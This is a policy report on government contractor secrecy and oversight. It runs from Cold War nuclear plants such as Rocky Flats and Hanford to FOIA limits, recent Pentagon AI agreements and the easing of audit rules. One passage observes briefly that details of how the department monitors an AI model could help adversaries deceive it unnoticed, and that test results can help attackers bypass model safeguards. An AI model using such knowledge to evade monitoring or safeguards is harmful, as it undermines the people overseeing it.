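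The parties settled in May 2016 for $375 million, in a deal that covered about 15,000 property owners. Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's $131 million, CBS News reported, and both companies expected the department to repay them in full. The department accepted liability for some claims but would not immediately say how much it would pay. Dow later told shareholders that the department had repaid the company's whole share in January 2017.

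The settlement was about 20 times the criminal fine, and the indemnity existed to pass that larger sum to taxpayers. The lawsuit also took 26 years, which is hard to reconcile with the "full and prompt" compensation that the law promises. It is harder to show that the indemnity made Rockwell careless. No public evidence shows that a manager considered the indemnity when weighing the risk of a leak, and the bonuses gave Rockwell a more immediate reason to neglect waste.

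### Secrecy as a defense against lawsuits

Indemnity meant that the government, rather than the companies, had to worry about lawsuits, and government officials could classify the evidence. In 1994, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate Cold War radiation research, including experiments in which doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium. The committee's *ACHRE Report*, published in October 1995, showed how the Atomic Energy Commission had used its power to keep information secret.

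In December 1946 an Army medical official recommended declassifying a paper on two of the plutonium patients because it revealed no protected information. The new commission's declassification officer blocked it in February 1947. He feared that the experimenters and the government would be open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless the experimenters had the right legal documents. That July, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois reported that two directors there thought releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused. A fuller report on the injections, completed in 1950, shaped safety rules for people working with plutonium, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

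A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo, quoted in the Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994), ordered secrecy for documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or "result in legal suits". The same year, the commission's medical adviser proposed that papers be unclassified only if, among other conditions, they would not provoke "adverse claims against the Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors". Until at least April 1949, insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical papers before their release.

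In public, the commission maintained that secrecy should be limited to national security. Contractors also had an interest in concealment. At the University of Rochester, where some of the injections took place, an official asked for advance notice of any declassification to protect one of the doctors from legal trouble.

The committee accepted that much Cold War secrecy was justified at first, and found that officials very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research after about 1950. A 1951 executive order restricted classification to national security, but officials kept withholding some embarrassing material informally. The lasting harm was to the records. Agencies often failed to ensure that exposed people could later find out what had happened to them, and without that evidence an injured person had little chance of winning a claim.

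### The Green Run

The best-known secret release took place at Hanford while General Electric ran it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force wanted to detect Soviet plutonium plants by the radioactive gases they gave off. Earlier flights over Hanford had detected the plant's emissions no more than two miles away because the plant filtered them. On October 25, 1949, the Air Force, the commission and General Electric agreed to release a larger amount.

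Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for at least 90 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium, so that most of the radioactive iodine could decay. For this test, on the night of December 2, workers processed "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers that removed iodine from the exhaust off. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) gives the recorded iodine release as about 7,800 curies (a unit of radioactivity), nearly twice the prediction. The weather turned bad and the cloud lingered nearby. Iodine in the thyroids of local animals reached about 80 times the permitted level.

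Nobody warned the public, and the test stayed secret until activists obtained Hanford's records in 1986. By then it was hard to establish who was responsible. One contractor official told GAO that his colleagues had judged the weather acceptable. Another said that the commission had not wanted to proceed but the Air Force had overruled it. Jack Healy, who worked for Hanford's radiation safety divisions, told the radiation committee that he had made the decision himself and recalled no pressure.

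The committee thought the health effects were limited, partly by luck, since nobody in 1949 knew that children take in radioactive iodine mainly through milk. Hanford's ordinary operations had released about eighty times as much iodine as the test between 1944 and 1947. The contractor's staff objected to a second test. Herbert Parker, who managed Hanford's radiation safety work, wrote that month that his divisions would "resist" one. The committee accepted the need to hide the test's purpose from the Soviet Union, but pointed out that officials can sometimes warn people of a hazard without explaining the reason for it. At Hanford, secrecy had usually taken priority. During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, but Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's secrecy.

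### The repairs

Congress dealt with the problems one at a time. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose experts have security clearances and can enter weapons plants and question the people who run them. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject the board's recommendations. The board solved much of the access problem, but it cannot fine anyone or order a plant to close, so the Energy Department, which wants the plants' output, still makes the final decision. In 2018 the department tried to narrow the board's access to information, and Congress reaffirmed that access the following year.

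In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past hazardous waste violations. Later that year, the Federal Facility Compliance Act ended the immunity that had weakened the regulators at Rocky Flats by letting states and the EPA penalize federal agencies much as they would a private company. The Energy Department still regulates most nuclear safety and worker safety at its weapons plants itself.

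Sick workers had to wait until 2000, when Congress set up a federal compensation program for people made ill by nuclear weapons work, including employees of the private shops that had handled uranium. It offered medical care and a payment of $150,000, usually for cancers linked to radiation or for lung disease caused by beryllium, a toxic metal used in weapons. Where records are too poor to estimate a worker's radiation dose, the government can presume that certain cancers came from the job, so the missing records count against the government rather than the claimant. Taxpayers, rather than the companies, have since paid more than $20 billion through the program, much of it to people who fell ill decades earlier.

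Contract management has been the most persistent problem. GAO put the Energy Department's contracting on its first list of high-risk federal programs in 1990 because the department had a record of supervising its contractors poorly. GAO has since narrowed the entry to the department's nuclear weapons and cleanup offices, dropping its science office in 2009. The weapons and cleanup offices were still on the list in GAO's 2025 update.

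### How much of the harm came from contracting

Government-run sites also polluted in secret. The Army carried out dozens of secret radioactive releases at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which it ran itself, while trying to develop radiation weapons. The damage was worse at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant, which also had no private contractor. The plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, and one of its waste tanks exploded in 1957. A government that urgently wants plutonium and has no outside safety oversight can do great damage even without private contractors.

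Urgency, ignorance and self-regulation probably explain most of the radiation that the American plants released, especially in the early years. Government officials also made the decision to classify the plutonium papers. The contractors were sometimes more cautious than the government, as Parker's objection and DuPont's evacuation plan show.

Contracting better explains why the department knew so little about Rocky Flats and why it was so hard to hold anyone responsible. If the department had run the plant itself, it would have employed the people who packed and stored the waste and could have questioned them directly. Instead, it had two part-time overseers who depended on what Rockwell chose to report. Government employees told the grand jury that it was not their job to make the contractor obey the law, and Rockwell could answer that the department had approved its actions. Production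 bonuses made matters worse, though a government manager under the same pressure might also have neglected the waste.

But contracting also gave the public a company to prosecute and sue. The grand jury could not indict the Energy Department, and the EPA could not take it to court, but Rockwell could plead guilty and the plant's neighbors could win damages from the company. The Army could not be held liable in the same way at Dugway. A later contractor at Rocky Flats, Kaiser-Hill, finished the cleanup in October 2005, more than a year ahead of schedule, under a contract that paid it more for finishing early and under budget. By then weapons production had stopped, the public knew what the work was, and the EPA and Colorado could inspect the work and enforce the law.

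## Which records the public can request

The Green Run became public because activists obtained Hanford's old records. The main legal tool for getting such records is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. Anyone can ask a federal agency for documents without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond and must release what it holds unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal to a judge.

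Requests usually take much longer than 20 days. The backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and many reporters no longer use the law for work more urgent than a book. The Energy Department, which is responsible for the weapons plants' records, adopted a policy that could have closed thousands of pending requests. The watchdog group American Oversight persuaded a federal court to strike it down in August (American Oversight, 2026).

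A request about a contractor's work can also fail when no exemption applies. FOIA covers only "agency records", and a private company is not an agency, even if the government pays for everything it does.

### What counts as an agency record

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The private researchers who did the study had kept the data, and the agency that funded them had a legal right to obtain it but had never exercised that right. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records, because FOIA does not cover records an agency could have obtained but didn't. It made no difference whether the government had relied on the study.

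*Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document that came into its possession in the legitimate course of its official duties. A contractor's report therefore usually qualifies if it is in the agency's files, but usually doesn't if it is only on the contractor's server.

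Courts occasionally make an exception and treat a contractor's records as agency records. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., did so for a contractor's tapes of survey data on teenage smoking because the agency had closely supervised the data's collection and analysis. That court looks at whether a document's author meant to keep control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far agency staff have read or relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files. But Sekera and Agostino (2017), in *Freedom of Information Act (In)Applicability to Government Contractors*, reviewed the cases in the Justice Department's FOIA manual and found that most went against people requesting contractors' records.

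The Burka exception depends on close supervision, but the government often hires companies so that it can leave the details to them. The division between "what" and "how" that Ramey defended would make it harder to argue that the government controlled a contractor's papers. When an agency supervises its contractors loosely, it therefore knows less about their work, and the public can get fewer of their records.

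The Tenth Circuit's decision in *Rocky Mountain Wild, Inc. v. United States Forest Service* (2018) shows how strictly a court can apply the test. A developer that wanted to swap private land for part of a national forest in Colorado hired a consultant to write the environmental study the Forest Service needed. The contract made the consultant's work the property of the Forest Service. An environmental group requested documents that the consultant and 13 subcontractors had never shared with the government. The appeals court ruled that they were not agency records. It agreed with the trial judge that owning the documents gave the Forest Service the ability to obtain them but no duty to do so.

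The trial judge had worried about a "blind spot" that would let an agency give a task to a contractor, review the work during a site visit, and ask for only the documents it was happy to release. The appeals court replied that the Forest Service had not done this, and that people can challenge an agency's decision under a different law, which lets a judge examine everything the agency considered. The environmental group had done so and won. That remedy works for a public land swap, but it would rarely help with a classified program, because outsiders would not know that an agency had made a decision.

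Congress has closed only part of the gap. In 1998 it partly reversed *Forsham* for research grants to universities, hospitals and nonprofits, but not for companies under contract. In 2007 it extended FOIA to agency records that a contractor maintains "for the purposes of records management". Senator Patrick Leahy described this as covering agency records held by private contractors, wherever they were. The Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* gives a narrower reading, in which files that an agency sends to a contractor for storage remain agency records. Papers that a contractor writes while doing its own job must still meet the *Tax Analysts* test.

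The Justice Department has the better argument about the text, since it is hard to describe a company that builds reactors as managing the government's records. The Tenth Circuit adopted the same reading. But this reading means that the 2007 amendment did almost nothing to open contractors' work to the public.

### The Energy Department's records clause

An agency can solve much of this problem in the contract. *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), the Energy Department's standard clause for its operating contractors, gives the government ownership of nearly all records they acquire or generate in doing the work. Contractors must also apply it to subcontractors whose work on site could expose people to radioactive materials, beryllium or certain other hazards.

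The contractor owns some records, including personnel and medical files, records of employees' concerns, legal files, confidential financial information and correspondence with corporate headquarters. The government can still inspect, copy and audit them, and it can ask for copies when the contract ends. If Rocky Flats were operating today under this clause, the government would own the plant's records of leaking waste, but Rockwell would own its managers' letters to headquarters about the bonuses they stood to lose by stopping production to deal with the waste.

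Government ownership alone might not satisfy a court, so a Department of Energy regulation also opens government-owned records to the public, even if only the contractor has them, unless a FOIA exemption applies. The department promises to apply this policy to maximize disclosure about the environment, public health, safety and employee grievances. However, the public can request legally privileged information and technical data with commercial value only if the government has a copy. The contractor decides whether to certify that releasing the technical data would harm it competitively.

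In 1998 a group that monitors Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, used this system to win access to a contractor's records. The judge relied on both the contract and the regulation as evidence that the department intended to control the records. New Mexico is in the Tenth Circuit, which has since decided that ownership by contract is not enough to show control. Access therefore depends heavily on the regulation, which the department could change without Congress's approval.

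### The exemptions

FOIA's first exemption lets an agency withhold properly classified information, even in an agency record. President Obama's 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with its plutonium papers. Judges can read classified documents privately to check whether they are properly classified, although they usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. The agency must release any unclassified parts that it can reasonably separate from the rest.

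The third exemption applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. One such law protects nuclear weapons design information, and another protects intelligence sources and methods. A law especially relevant to AI companies lets the Defense Department withhold, for five years, the proposals, business plans and confidential technical information that firms submit when seeking other transaction agreements.

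The fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. For decades, most courts asked whether releasing the information would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each store received from the federal food stamp program. The Supreme Court rejected the older test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

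The ruling made it much easier for a contractor to keep its information private, because most companies can show that they do not publish their test results or technical plans. A 2016 law requires agencies to release information unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, but judges have disagreed about what this requirement adds for business information. A contractor that learns an agency is about to release its documents can also sue to stop the release.

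The fifth exemption protects legal advice and internal government deliberations, including many drafts. It is meant to let officials argue frankly before they decide.

An agency sometimes refuses to confirm or deny that it has the records someone requests. People call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Howard Hughes's company provided the cover story that the ship was mining the seabed. The CIA gave this response when the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of its efforts to keep the operation out of the press. In 1976, an appeals court accepted that an agency could do this, but required it to explain its reasons in public as fully as it could.

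In 2012, a federal appeals court let the National Security Agency refuse to confirm or deny that it had records of its dealings with Google, which a privacy group had requested after hackers attacked the company. Unacknowledged special access programs need this kind of protection, because an agency that listed its withheld records would reveal that the program exists. But a requester who cannot find out whether records exist has very little basis for arguing that the government should release them.

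### One safety report under two contracts

Suppose a company tests the shutdown system of a classified machine and finds that the system fails once in every 50 trials. The engineers write an 80-page report. Twenty pages contain classified details of the machine, and the other 60 describe the tests, the failures and the repairs the engineers recommend.

If an operating contractor's agreement includes the Energy Department's ownership clause, the government owns a report as soon as the contractor's engineers write it. The public can request and get the report even if it has never left the contractor's server. The department will withhold the classified pages, and may withhold others if the contractor certifies that they have commercial value and the government does not have a copy. It must release the rest. If it refuses and the requester sues, the department normally has to describe the report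 and explain to a judge why it is withholding each part.

A contractor might work under an agreement that lets it keep its files, including its full report, and requires it to give the government only a two-page summary. The summary is an agency record, although the department may withhold it as classified or confidential. The full report is not an agency record, and the department can truthfully answer that it does not have a copy. If an official obtains a copy, the report becomes open to requests, so an official who wants to avoid publicity has a reason not to ask for one.

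The public cannot obtain the 20 classified pages under either contract. Under the second, it also cannot obtain the 60 unclassified pages and quite possibly won't learn that anyone wrote them.

### The 2026 lawsuit over military AI contracts

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes of military AI. These contracts opened the way for AI models to run on the department's classified networks. Public award data included little about them. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's other transaction agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, although the department had announced $200 million.

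*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that The Intercept sued under FOIA, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies. The agreements themselves are clearly agency records because the Pentagon signed them and holds copies.

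The documents show a closer relationship than a software sale. All four companies agreed to share information about how well their models perform and where the technology is going, and to comment on the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they could receive datasets for testing models on military tasks and briefings on military missions and threats. Google agreed to brief the department, in classified and unclassified settings, on how American adversaries use AI.

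The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, because the department believed they knew more than it did about those models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the department should rely on independent assessments. It makes sense to ask a model's developers what might go wrong with it, but they could give many of these forecasts in briefings or exercises. The public can request a record of a spoken warning only if somebody writes it down and the government keeps a copy.

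Later versions of the contracts added new work, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic refused to expand its agreement to classified networks without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a decision that one federal court overturned and another upheld in September 2026, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

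OpenAI reached a deal for the classified networks on February 27, 2026. The amended contract lets the company place its engineers with military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The released documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified network agreements, so this does not show that those companies face less oversight.

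The public learned more about OpenAI's limits from the company than from the government. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, describes added language against using the company's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also reports an assurance that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This was useful, but OpenAI chose what to publish, and readers could not compare its account with the complete contract.

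### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon of mass destruction. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, labeled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6 indicates that the company agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

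OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final contract did not include it. But The Intercept had asked the department only for final contracts and had told it to exclude drafts. None of the documents The Intercept received was marked as a draft.

When the reporters asked whether the document was final, the Justice Department lawyer defending the case confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the answer because the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the government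 would provide the correct one, but could not say when.

OpenAI may well be right. Two versions of an amendment could have had the same number, in which case the February 6 signatures would refer to the version without the clause. The Defense Department's spokesman also said that the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI, but unlike the company's statement, his did not cover contracts that were no longer active. Both organizations would be embarrassed if the clause turned out to be real, and neither gave the reporters the signed text.

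The next version of the contract, dated February 27, has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of it, so readers cannot tell whether the department dropped the idea or reworded it. The government's own lawyer could not reliably say which contract was in force. Even if the clause was only a proposal, the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse its requests, and the public found out because somebody apparently released the wrong file.

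A low refusal rate is not necessarily reckless, because a military analyst has to read about bombs and attacks, and a model that refuses to discuss them is useless for the job. The risk depends on which refusals the department wanted to remove, and the document did not list them.

### The unpublished rules for releasing AI models

A second lawsuit concerns how the government treats AI models before their public release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government exclusive access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them. In August, a White House official told reporters that the rules were complete, but did not publish them. The official reportedly said that the rules were unclassified, but that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

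Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on September 1, seeks the system's rules, the names of its participants and its legal basis, but not the classified tests that determine which models the system covers. The nonprofit argues that the government has already shared the rules with selected AI companies, so the rules are hidden mainly from the public, Congress and those companies' competitors.

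The government agreed in September to a process for Protect Democracy's request for records on its AI testing framework but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. These include the seven-page rules for the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited the exemptions for classified information, information kept secret by statute, and internal deliberations.

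The use of the classification exemption is surprising because an official had reportedly described the document as unclassified. Officials may have decided later that some of it was sensitive, and the 2009 executive order allows them to classify information after receiving a request if senior officials take part. The exemption for deliberations looks weaker, since the rules were finished and, if Protect Democracy is right, companies outside the government had already read them.

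Even this refusal gave the public some information, because the government had to defend it with an index listing the document's title, date and length and the exemptions it was relying on. Protect Democracy can use that index to argue its case before a judge. A company that kept a similar document in its own files would not have to list it.

### The case for keeping contracts secret

The government has good reasons to withhold some of this information. Anyone can make a FOIA request, and an agency that gives a document to a reporter cannot realistically keep it from a foreign intelligence service. A list of the tasks a company has agreed to work on could reveal what the military can and cannot do. A description of how the department monitors an AI model might help an adversary deceive the model without being noticed. Details that are harmless on their own can also be harmful when combined,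 and courts often accept this argument because officials know more than judges about what an adversary already has.

Companies have legitimate secrets too. Competitors can learn from test results which training methods work, and attackers can learn how to get around a model's safeguards. If working for the government meant publishing this information, some of the most capable companies might refuse, leaving the military with worse technology. Even the Energy Department, which opens most of its contractors' records to the public, exempts commercially valuable data.

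These arguments justify hiding technical details more easily than they justify hiding the terms of a contract. The public can discuss whether a military model should be able to refuse an order without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI has published some of its restrictions on surveillance, which suggests that the government could safely release similar terms. A section on oversight may contain both sensitive technical details and ordinary facts, such as which official is responsible, and the department is supposed to release the ordinary facts if it can separate them.

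Agencies also redact information about unclassified work. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that provides generative AI to the military. When reporters requested documents about the contract, the laboratory sent them page after page entirely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*. Some of the redacted text may have been trade secrets, but it is hard to believe that all of it was.

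## Who can audit the money and the work

Auditors can read documents that the public cannot request, so in a secret program they are the main check on whether the government got what it paid for. Four bodies do most of the auditing of defense contracts. Each has access only under certain conditions, which may depend on the type of contract, the sum of money involved, a particular clause or a place on a list. Since 2025, Congress and the Pentagon have narrowed several of these grounds for access.

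### What lets each auditor in

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, the Pentagon's accounting service, checks contractors' price proposals, billed costs and the bookkeeping behind them. It has a group of auditors with security clearances for classified programs. Their access depends on the contract. They can inspect a firm's records if the government has agreed to repay its costs or has required it to certify its cost data. They have little to examine when several firms competed for a fixed-price contract. The agency can only advise, and the contracting officer may settle for less than the auditors recommend.

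The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates fraud and waste, can choose what to examine and subpoena a company's records, whatever the contract's value or terms. But the defense secretary can stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that involves intelligence, operational plans or other sensitive matters if he decides that national security requires it. DuPont's wartime contract gave the secretary of war a similar veto over investigators. The modern version is better because the inspector general must report the veto to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then explain it. However, the inspector general can be fired. President Trump fired the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

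GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but its access to a company's records depends on the contract. The U.S. Code requires ordinary contracts, except those awarded by sealed bid, to let GAO examine the contractor's records that directly relate to the work. The Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets GAO subpoena a company, but only for records that a law or the company's own agreement already entitles it to see.

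The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, judges whether a system works rather than what it costs. Congress created the office in 1983. Before then, according to the watchdog group POGO, the military gave troops weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and some failed in combat. The military services run the tests. For programs on its oversight list, which includes the largest weapons programs and others the director chooses, the office approves the test plans, reviews the results and reports to Congress. For other programs, the service that wants the weapon also decides whether it works.

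### Certified cost data and accounting standards

The rules on certified cost or pricing data are one of two sets of rules that give auditors most of their power to recover money. They apply to purchases where neither competition nor a commercial market shows what the price should be. The firm must disclose every fact that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation, including suppliers' quotes and management decisions that could change its costs, and then certify that the data are accurate, complete and current.

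Suppose a firm tells the government that the chips for a secret computer will cost $40 million when it already has a supplier's quote for $32 million, and the two sides agree on a price based on the higher figure. If auditors later find the quote, the government can cut the price by the $8 million difference and charge interest. If the firm hid the quote knowingly, it may also face a fraud case. If the firm never had to certify its cost data, however, withholding the quote may count as ordinary bargaining.

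Cost accounting standards govern how a company divides shared costs among its customers. For example, a company might spend $100 million a year on a computing center and use 30% of its capacity for a government contract that repays costs. The other 70% serves commercial customers who pay fixed prices. The company has a reason to assign more than $30 million to the government, because its other customers will not pay more if their share rises. The standards require a consistent method of dividing such costs, and the largest contractors must disclose their method in writing. If a company breaks the rules and the government pays more as a result, the government can recover the difference with interest.

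A third set of rules, the federal cost principles, lists what the government will not repay, such as alcohol, lobbying and concert tickets. Many defense contracts also require contractors to maintain approved systems for accounting, estimating and purchasing, and the Pentagon can withhold payments if it finds serious weaknesses in them.

### How Congress moved the thresholds

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, raised the dollar thresholds for these rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the threshold for certified data on defense contracts rose from $2.5 million to $10 million, and the threshold at which the accounting standards can apply to a contract rose from $2.5 million to $35 million. The threshold for full coverage, which requires a firm to follow all of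 the standards, rose from $50 million to $100 million.

The certified-data change affects only contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's procurement blog. Older contracts keep the lower threshold, usually even when modified, so both thresholds will be in use for years. Contracting officers must still determine that a price is fair. Below $10 million they can ask for cost data without a certificate, but they then lose the easiest way to recover money if the data are wrong.

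The government is also cutting back the accounting standards. In July the board that writes them abolished two and most of two others (Smith 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). In September the Pentagon announced that it would replace government-only accounting rules with generally accepted accounting principles, the rules American companies use to report to investors. The aim is to make it easier for companies to do business with the department, according to Cohn (2026, *Pentagon to start using U.S. GAAP instead of cost accounting*). David Berteau, a procurement expert quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026), called the memo "a huge step" but expected a "long journey" before it changed contracts.

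The plan would spare companies from following two sets of accounting rules. But investors mainly want to know whether the company as a whole makes money. A company can report its total computing costs correctly to shareholders and still charge the government too large a share of them, so the Pentagon will need another rule for dividing costs on contracts where it still reimburses them.

### Section 1826

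Section 1826 of the same act matters more for technology companies because it exempts "nontraditional defense contractors" from certified-data requirements, the federal cost principles and the business-system rules, at any contract value. A firm qualifies if it has not worked on a defense contract subject to full accounting-standards coverage for at least a year before the government asks for bids.

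The definition of a "nontraditional defense contractor" covers far more than startups. Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) reports an estimate by George Mason University's Baroni Center that only 7.5% of defense firms could not qualify. That group presumably includes the biggest weapons makers and so receives far more than 7.5% of the money. The estimate came before Congress doubled the threshold for full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, which will let more firms qualify.

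The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), written by two lawyers who advise contractors, explains how far the exemption could extend. The test has no limit on size or revenue and applies to each legal entity separately, so one subsidiary may qualify while its sister company does not. A firm that loses the status regains it a year after its last fully covered contract ends. The lawyers argue that large foreign arms manufacturers qualify permanently, because existing rules never subject them to all the standards. Regulators have not finished writing the rules and could still reject some of these readings.

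The Pentagon can set the exemption aside, but a senior contracting official must justify the decision in writing, and the department must notify Congress within 60 days and describe how it first tried to adapt its approach. Congress has therefore reversed the usual burden, so that officials must justify applying the old checks rather than waiving them.

Under the exemption, officials must still find the price reasonable. Some bans on reimbursing costs, including the one on alcohol, still apply because they come from statutes that section 1826 did not repeal. Section 1826 also did not change the government's separate right to inspect records on contracts that reimburse costs. An auditor could still read a nontraditional firm's books, but most of the rules for deciding which costs to refuse would no longer apply.

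### What GAO found about prototype agreements

None of these rules cover other transaction agreements unless officials negotiate similar terms. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) shows that the Pentagon's commitments through prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, including over $16 billion for prototypes.

The Pentagon could not say how many of the prototypes led to production. It tracks production agreements but not the standard contracts that may follow a prototype, so it asks its agreements officers to report those contracts by hand. GAO checked 48 contracts listed as standard production contracts in the fiscal 2023 figures sent to Congress and found that only seven were. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request.

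It is also hard to find out who did the work. About half of the prototype money went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a management organization runs for the government. GAO examined 2,431 records of consortium projects from fiscal 2023 and 2024, and 395 of them named the management organization instead of the firm doing the work.

Some projects under these agreements have gone badly. In 2018, the Pentagon's clearance inspectors used one to develop a computer system for background investigations. They planned to have it fully running in 2019, but it fell years behind. By April 2025, they had committed $324 million to a follow-on production agreement. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then reduced the program after technical problems. By then it had committed about $1.4 billion. GAO warns that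 these agreements can reduce oversight of contractors' costs, but it does not blame the type of agreement for such failures. Ordinary contracts also produce late and faulty systems.

### The clause that lets GAO in

Congress provided for GAO to audit prototype agreements. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* requires any agreement that pays more than $5 million to let GAO examine the records of every company taking part, with several exceptions.

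The clause does not apply to a company that has made no other agreement giving the government audit access in the past year. If the company's only government deals in that year were cooperative agreements or other transaction agreements, GAO can see only the types of records those deals opened to the government. A senior contracting official can also waive the clause in the public interest, but must send Congress and GAO the reasons before signing. GAO's right to examine records ends three years after the last payment, though a program can stay secret much longer, as Hanford's Green Run did for 37 years.

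The exception for newcomers makes sense for a small firm that might otherwise refuse to take part, but it has no size limit. A large company that signs an agreement without an audit clause may still count as a newcomer when it signs the next one, because it has not given the government audit access. The exception also covers a "subordinate element" of a company, which might let a new division avoid the clause even if its parent could not.

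### A $200 million agreement with an AI company

Suppose the Pentagon signs a prototype agreement with an AI company to adapt its model for a classified network. The agreement is worth $200 million, the ceiling for each of the department's four AI agreements in 2025. The company sells mainly to businesses and has never held a fully covered defense contract. The Pentagon will pay fixed sums as the company reaches agreed milestones.

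| Check | What starts it | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data | A defense contract above $10 million with no competition or market price | Never starts. This is not a standard contract, and section 1826 would exempt the company even if it were. |
| Cost accounting standards | A negotiated contract above $35 million, with full coverage from $100 million | Never start. |
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | A contract that repays costs, certified data or a negotiated audit clause | Starts only if the Pentagon negotiates it. |
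| GAO | A prototype agreement above $5 million | Applies by default, but not to a company without recent audit-access agreements. Officials can also waive it. |
| Inspector general | The inspector general's own decision | Applies. The defense secretary can block it on national security grounds. |
| Independent weapons tester | A place on the oversight list | Probably never starts. |
| Notice to Congress before signing | A prototype expected to cost more than $500 million | Not required. |

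Because the agreement exceeds $100 million, a senior contracting official must state in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. The organization that wants the prototype makes that judgment itself. The inspector general is the only outside auditor with a firm right of access, and would have to select this agreement from among thousands to audit it.

GAO's access to a company's records depends on the company's recent contracts. GAO can examine the records if the company signed an ordinary contract with an audit clause eight months earlier, but not if its earlier sales gave the government no audit rights, even when the work, price and secrecy are identical. Unlike a waiver, the newcomer exception does not require a notice to Congress.

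The lack of cost data may not matter much if the Pentagon is buying nearly the same product as thousands of businesses, because the prices they pay are a fair guide. It matters more if most of the $200 million pays for a special version that no other customer can buy. In that case, the milestones show that the company delivered something, but not whether the work cost it $60 million or $180 million.

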